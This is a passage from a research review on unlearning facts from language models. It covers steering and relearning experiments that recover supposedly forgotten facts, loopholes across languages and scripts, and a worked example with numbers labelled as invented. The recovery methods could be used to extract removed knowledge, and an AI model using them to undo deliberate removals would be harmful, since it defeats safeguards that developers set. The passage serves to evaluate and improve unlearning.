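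Their recovery experiment is much better evidence. They measured how hidden states shift when the model unlearns other authors, then reversed that shift in the model that had unlearned the target authors. This single steering direction restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, while random changes of the same size restored far less. The missing facts must still have been in the weights, because a direction taken from other authors couldn't have supplied them, just as the hidden states that Jang and colleagues swapped in from other countries couldn't have supplied a capital.

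The percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues used the forgotten facts to choose the strength of the intervention. The facts Qwen didn't recover may be gone, or they may be blocked in a different way. The method also restored knowledge in Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, neither of which trains the model to refuse, so knowledge can be blocked without a learned refusal.

A direction computed from English questions also restored answers in the other four languages. This shows that the languages share the block, but not that they share a single store, because five separate copies behind one block would come back in the same way. Even if a model scores low in every language, a developer can't rule out recovery, at least by someone who can change the model's internal activations. Much of what transferred between languages in these experiments was suppression, which can't show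 whether the languages share a store.

### Retraining on other facts

Relearning is another way to test whether a fact is still in the model. According to Sondej and Yang, Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that models could recover supposedly unlearned facts after training on an independent set of facts. Sondej and Yang adopted a version of this test in which the researcher makes the model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on 80 percent of them and tests it on the other 20 percent.

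How much forgotten knowledge returns depends on the unlearning method. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an attacker retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics. The model then answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 after 1,000. Sondej and Yang found that recovery increased with the side effects of unlearning. Retraining did not undo forgetting that occurred before the model's error on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 percent, but it could undo most of the forgetting after that point. They suggest that careless unlearning breaks general representations, such as the idea of a capital, and that training on other facts repairs them.

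Retraining can also repair a model without restoring the target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had nearly destroyed. Retraining raised its general accuracy from 26 to 55 percent and its score on the forgotten material by 17 points. Researchers should therefore track control facts during relearning as well as unlearning.

Retraining on the forgotten fact itself is harder to interpret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a small model, and it came back after one to three training steps on the secret. But a model can sometimes learn a new fact quickly, so speed alone doesn't show that anything had survived the edit. Training on background text without the secret never brought it back.

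Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which kind of retraining data matters most. They made a Llama-2 model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. A typical test question gave a birthplace and a date of birth and asked for the name. They compared two sets of retraining data:

- **Same people, other questions:** for example, in which city and country a forgotten author was born.
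- **Other people, same question:** the full names of authors the model had never been asked to forget.

The second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none, while the second restored some after only a few updates. The access account predicts this result, since the second set contained none of the missing names.

The first set included the statement that a particular author was born in Kuwait City. This is part of the link needed to answer the test question, but in the opposite direction, and it didn't help, as one would expect from the research on reversed questions.

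Similar wording may also explain an odd result with the Harry Potter books. Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored forgotten answers about as well as retraining on descriptions of the characters. But they scored answers by word overlap with the original answers and took the best score from any retraining step. A damaged model would gain some overlap just by writing normal sentences again.

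### Relearning in one form and testing another

To test storage more directly, a researcher would change the form between relearning and testing. She first unlearns King's birth year and many similar facts until the model fails both open and multiple-choice questions about them. Then she reteaches half of the facts through open questions and tests all of them in multiple choice. She also teaches some entirely new facts through open questions, to see how far ordinary learning spreads. The accounts predict different results in multiple choice:

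| Facts tested | One store, erased | Separate copies, both erased | Facts intact, routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten and retaught | Return | Stay lost | Return if retraining lifts a block that both forms share |
| Forgotten, not retaught | Stay lost | Stay lost | Return under the same condition |
| New | Become available | Stay unavailable | Become available if the two forms share a store |

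The second row tests for suppression. If the facts there stay lost, the first row gives evidence about storage. But even a full return in the first row would show only that the model now stores retaught facts in a shared way. It might have held two copies before unlearning and built one common record afterward. The third row helps show whether any of the old record survived. If retaught facts return in multiple choice much faster than new facts spread to that format, some trace probably did.

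The main experiment by Yoon and colleagues covers only part of this. Their more successful retraining set left out the forgotten facts, as in the second row of the table, but it used the same kind of question as the test. It therefore shows that unlearning had suppressed some of the names, but not whether removing the suppression for one form of question would also remove it for another. It also didn't reteach the forgotten names, which the first row requires. Their comparison shows that a researcher who retrained only on other questions about the same people, and saw no recovery, might wrongly conclude that the names were gone, when a few questions about different people would have brought some of them back.

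## Working through one fact and choosing the forget set

None of these tests alone can show how a model stores a fact, so a developer has to run several on the same fact and compare the results. Suppose she has to remove Stephen King's birth year from a model and cares about four query forms: completion, open question, multiple choice and German. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Starting scores and the access check

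She writes twenty wordings for each form and averages the probability of the right answer, corrected so that guessing scores 0. The model scores 93 on completions, 90 on open questions, 88 on multiple choice and 31 on German questions.

A German score of 31 has little room to fall, so she could learn almost nothing about German from testing it after unlearning. She therefore puts five German questions about other authors' birth years, with their answers, in the prompt, and the score rises to 86. None of the five mentions King or 1947, so the year must have come from the weights. The examples might also have made "1947" a more common answer in general, so she asks the same question about an invented author. The model almost never answers 1947. She keeps the five examples in all her later German tests. Training the model on German questions would also have raised the score, but it could have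 changed how the model stores the year.

### Ablation, unlearning and relearning

She then runs four experiments:

1. **Ablation:** she finds the parts of the model that the open question needs, switches them off and tests every form. She doesn't reward the search for sparing other forms, since that would favor separate parts.
2. **Unlearning through one form:** she makes a fresh copy of the model unlearn the birth years of King and 49 other authors, using only open questions.
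3. **Unlearning through all four forms:** she does the same with another fresh copy until every form scores close to 0.
4. **Relearning:** she takes two copies of the model from step 3. She retrains one on open questions about the other 49 authors, and the other on open questions about King.

The table shows what percentage of the starting score would remain under each account. "Others" is the average of the three forms besides the open question.

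| Score left | Shared store: open | Shared store: others | Separate copies: open | Separate copies: others | Blocked route: open | Blocked route: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 8 | 15 | 9 | 93 | 7 | 93 |
| Same ablation, tested on other authors | 96 | 97 | 95 | 97 | 15 | 94 |
| Unlearning through open questions | 6 | 19 | 5 | 91 | 5 | 90 |
| Unlearning through all forms | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
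| Then retraining on the other 49 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 81 | 9 |
| Or reteaching King's year | 97 | 85 | 95 | 8 | 96 | 10 |

If the fact is stored once, the parts of the model needed to answer the open question are also needed for every other form of the question, but not for questions about other authors. Unlearning the fact through open questions then carries over to the other forms, and so does reteaching it. As a comparison for the reteaching, she should also teach the model an invented author's birth year in the same way.

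The columns for separate copies and a blocked route are nearly identical in four of the six rows. They differ in the row for the ablation tested on other authors, because a route serves many facts, and in the row for retraining on the other 49, because retraining can reopen a route but can't restore an erased copy.

Blocking a stage that all four forms use would lower every score, just as erasing a shared store would. Only the retraining could distinguish the two, and it might not.

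### A mixed result

The results for a real fact may not match any of these patterns. For the next table, she retrained the model on the other 49 authors separately in each form and tested King's year in that same form.

| Score left | Completion | Open question | Multiple choice | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning through open questions | 17 | 6 | 89 | 92 |
| Unlearning through all forms | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
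| Then retraining on the other 49, in the form tested | 6 | 7 | 8 | 74 |
| Or reteaching King's year through open questions | 88 | 96 | 11 | 9 |

When the model loses or regains the year in completions, it does the same in open questions, so the two formats probably share a stored record. It answers multiple-choice questions as if it had a separate copy of the fact for them.

The German results are harder to interpret. Unlearning through open questions barely affected the German answer, which also suggests a separate copy. But German questions about other authors bring King's year back, so unlearning in German had only blocked it. If the copy behind completions and open questions is really gone, the German answer must come from another one. A separate copy, like a shared one, can be blocked instead of erased, so she has to find out both which forms share a copy and whether unlearning erased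 each copy.

She should look at the other 49 facts one by one as well, since an average can hide differences between them.

### Common misreadings

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| German scores are low after unlearning | Unlearning removed the German answer | Compare with the score before unlearning, with solved examples in the prompt |
| Every form fails | Unlearning erased a shared record | Test similar facts she meant to keep, then retrain on other forgotten facts |
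| One form still works | That form has its own copy | Repeat the ablation on other authors |
| The year is gone in every form | Unlearning removed only the year | Ask for King's profession and for other events of 1947 |
| New wordings also fail | Forgetting is general | Test whole query forms left out of the forget set, and questions that don't name King |
| The year returns quickly after reteaching | It was there all along | Teach a new fact in the same way and compare the speed |

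A model that never learned the facts is an even better comparison than the level of guessing. Researchers who teach a model invented facts can also train a comparison model by leaving those facts out of its training. For a fact from pretraining, this is usually too expensive.

### When the forms share a store

If all four forms share a record, adding more wordings to the forget set should help little. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports a result that fits this. Training without rewordings led to about as much forgetting as training with them, although some methods differed in how well they preserved other knowledge. Instead of adding wordings, the developer should target the shared stage, for example by training only the layers that look up the fact. She should then retrain the model on other facts to check whether this one was removed.

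She also needs a retain set that marks where forgetting should stop. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. In one experiment, the retain set covered other space missions but not the shuttle's earlier flights. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 44 percent of the questions about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster. Afterward it answered between 0 and 16 percent correctly, depending on the method. When the retain set included such questions, the model scored 36 percent with the best method.

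For King, the retain set should include his profession and birthplace, the birth years of other authors, and other events of 1947.

### When the forms have separate copies

If the fact is stored in separate copies, the forget set needs examples from every group of forms that share a record. In the mixed case, that means open questions, multiple choice and German. The developer can hold out completions to test the first group. To test the other two, she needs related forms that she hasn't trained on, such as true-or-false questions and German completions.

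Peleg and colleagues compared a narrow forget set with a wider one. The narrow set had only direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The wider set added reversed questions, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. Neither set contained indirect questions, which replace the name with a description such as "the disaster of January 1986". The table shows the percentage of facts the model still gave in response to at least one wording. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and RMU pushes the hidden states for the forget set in a random direction.

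| Method | Direct or indirect: narrow set | Direct or indirect: wider set | Reversed: narrow set | Reversed: wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| NPO | 28 | 12 | 92 | 0 |
| RMU | 80 | 68 | 100 | 96 |

For NPO, the wider forget set solved the problem with reversed questions, but that set included reversed questions. The gain on indirect questions is a better test of transfer, and it was small. The number of facts exposed by indirect but not direct questions fell from three with the narrow set to one with the wider set. The researchers also widened the retain set and chose new training settings, so the larger forget set may not account for all of the improvement.

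RMU failed for a different reason. After RMU training on the narrow set, the model produced gibberish on all ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger", including one about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. When the researchers wrote the word in lowercase, the model gave normal, though often wrong, answers. RMU had apparently disrupted how the model processed the name and left the facts in place, so the model could still retrieve them when a question didn't include the name.

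### Adding languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of adding each language to the forget set. For each of the nine combinations of three models and three sets of six languages, they taught the model about TOFU's fictional authors in all six languages. They then used a simpler variant of NPO to unlearn some of those authors in one or more of the languages. To compare forget sets fairly, they stopped each run at about the same amount of forgetting in the languages it covered. The table shows averages across the nine models and all six languages.

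| Languages in the forget set | Answers that gave the whole fact | Gibberish | Fall in probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3% | 3.1% | 12.9 points |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 10.5 points |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 13.0 points |

Most of the gain came from the first three languages, though the researchers picked the best three after seeing the results. The clearest side effect was gibberish, which became five times as common. Using six languages harmed retained facts about as much as using English alone. Even with every language in the forget set, the models still gave the whole fact in about one answer in seven.

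In the languages left out of the forget set, Skow and colleagues measured how much more probable the right answer was than in a model that had never learned the fact. Averaged over all choices of languages, 82 percent of this advantage remained when the forget set covered one language, 59 percent when it covered two, and 36 percent when it covered three. If each language had a fully separate copy of the fact, the figure should have stayed near 100 percent. The languages probably share part of their storage or part of their routes, but some of the fall may come from damage that spreads as the forget set grows.

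The choice of languages also matters. In the set with the most varied scripts, Japanese was the worst single language for all three models, yet the best group of three included it every time. A language that transfers poorly by itself may cover something the others miss. These rankings come from one training run each, so the exact order is uncertain.

Skow and colleagues therefore developed a method that chooses languages by coverage. Using harmless questions, it measures whether the model's hidden state for a question in one language is closer to the hidden state for its translation than to those for other questions in the second language. It then looks for a group of languages such that every language left out is close to at least one in the group. On new sets of facts, choosing languages this way left 8 to 27 percent less of the advantage in the omitted languages than an average choice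 did. A developer could try the same approach with query forms, though the study tested only languages.

Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it accessible in another script of the same language. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers in Hindi script. For one question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was written in Hindi script. The answer had the same tokens in both cases, so the method can't simply have suppressed those tokens everywhere.

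### When only access has failed

If unlearning has only blocked the fact, the developer shouldn't treat the model's failure to answer as proof of removal, however many forms of the question it fails on. She should change the unlearning method and repeat the tests with solved examples, reasoning and retraining.

A low training loss isn't evidence of removal either. Peleg and colleagues trained a model to refuse immediately after each question, and the loss fell below one millionth. The model still gave 12 of the 25 facts in response to at least one wording. When they also trained it to switch to a refusal after it had begun the right answer, it gave none of the 25, but four came back after retraining. In their main relearning tests, they retrained only on the retain set, which doesn't contain the forgotten facts. If they did the same here, at least those four facts were still in the weights.

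### How the original training text affects unlearning

A developer who controls the training text can prepare for later unlearning requests. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, reported that models more easily unlearn facts they learned from several wordings. In an expanded version, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on which facts have several wordings.

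They trained models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, then unlearned 100 of the facts. They used some new wordings for unlearning and others for testing. As unlearning proceeded, they plotted how much of the retained knowledge was left against how much of the target knowledge was, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, while 1 would mean it loses all the target knowledge before any of the retained knowledge. The table gives the results for gradient ascent with one wording per fact.

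| Training text | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings, only for facts to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings, only for facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings for all facts | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| A paragraph about each person | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same paragraphs, forgetting whole people | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 |

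The second row fits both explanations. Three wordings could leave three copies to erase, but the model also saw those facts three times as often, which could leave a single, stronger record that is harder to erase. There was no comparison with one sentence repeated three times to separate the two.

When every fact has three wordings, the facts no longer differ in exposure. Unlearning was then slightly more selective in most comparisons, including those that used other methods or TOFU's fictional authors. This mildly favors a shared representation, because varied text teaches a model to rely on what the wordings have in common. An unfamiliar wording in the forget set can then reach the same record as an unfamiliar wording in the test. The experiment didn't compare query forms as different as open questions and multiple choice, so it can't show whether those share a record.

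For models trained on one wording per fact, using three new wordings in the forget set instead of one raised the area by 0.01 to 0.07 on the facts about invented people, but made no difference for the TOFU authors.

When each paragraph covered several facts about a person, gradient ascent removed the target facts no faster than the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model ties all these facts to the person's name, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found with varied biographies. In the toy memory, the keys for King's birth year and his profession would then overlap heavily, so erasing one fact would also damage the other. Putting each fact in its own sentence reduced the problem, but developers rarely control how a biography presents its facts.

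### Reserving neurons for repeated text

A more ambitious approach is to decide during training where the model will store material that someone may later want removed. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried confining all training on repeated texts to certain neurons. The model learned less from those texts, and removing the neurons still harmed its general abilities.

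Their final method lets every text train the shared neurons, but also reserves some neurons in each MLP layer (30 percent in the small experiments). Each document has a label that switches on the same subset of reserved neurons each time it appears. The shared neurons keep learning general patterns because those recur in many documents. Training on other documents tends to erase wording that appears in only one document from the shared neurons, but that document's reserved neurons keep it because they are mostly switched off during that training. After training, the developer deletes all the reserved neurons.

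The researchers trained a small model on 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times. With ordinary training, the model's prediction error on these stories fell almost to zero. With the new method, the error after deletion was about two-thirds as high as in a model that hadn't memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and unseen stories, without making predictions on unseen stories noticeably worse. It still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions had the wrong label, but much less well at 50 percent.

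Ghosal and colleagues tested only the memorization of exact text and haven't yet tested whether someone could extract the text by other means. They also deleted all the reserved neurons at once. Removing a single document would be harder because many documents share each neuron.

Facts are harder still. King's birth year appears in biographies, quizzes and lists in many languages, and each document would have its own label. The model would learn the year as a general pattern in the shared neurons, where deletion wouldn't remove it. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the same label to every text that states the fact, which means knowing before training which facts someone might later want removed.
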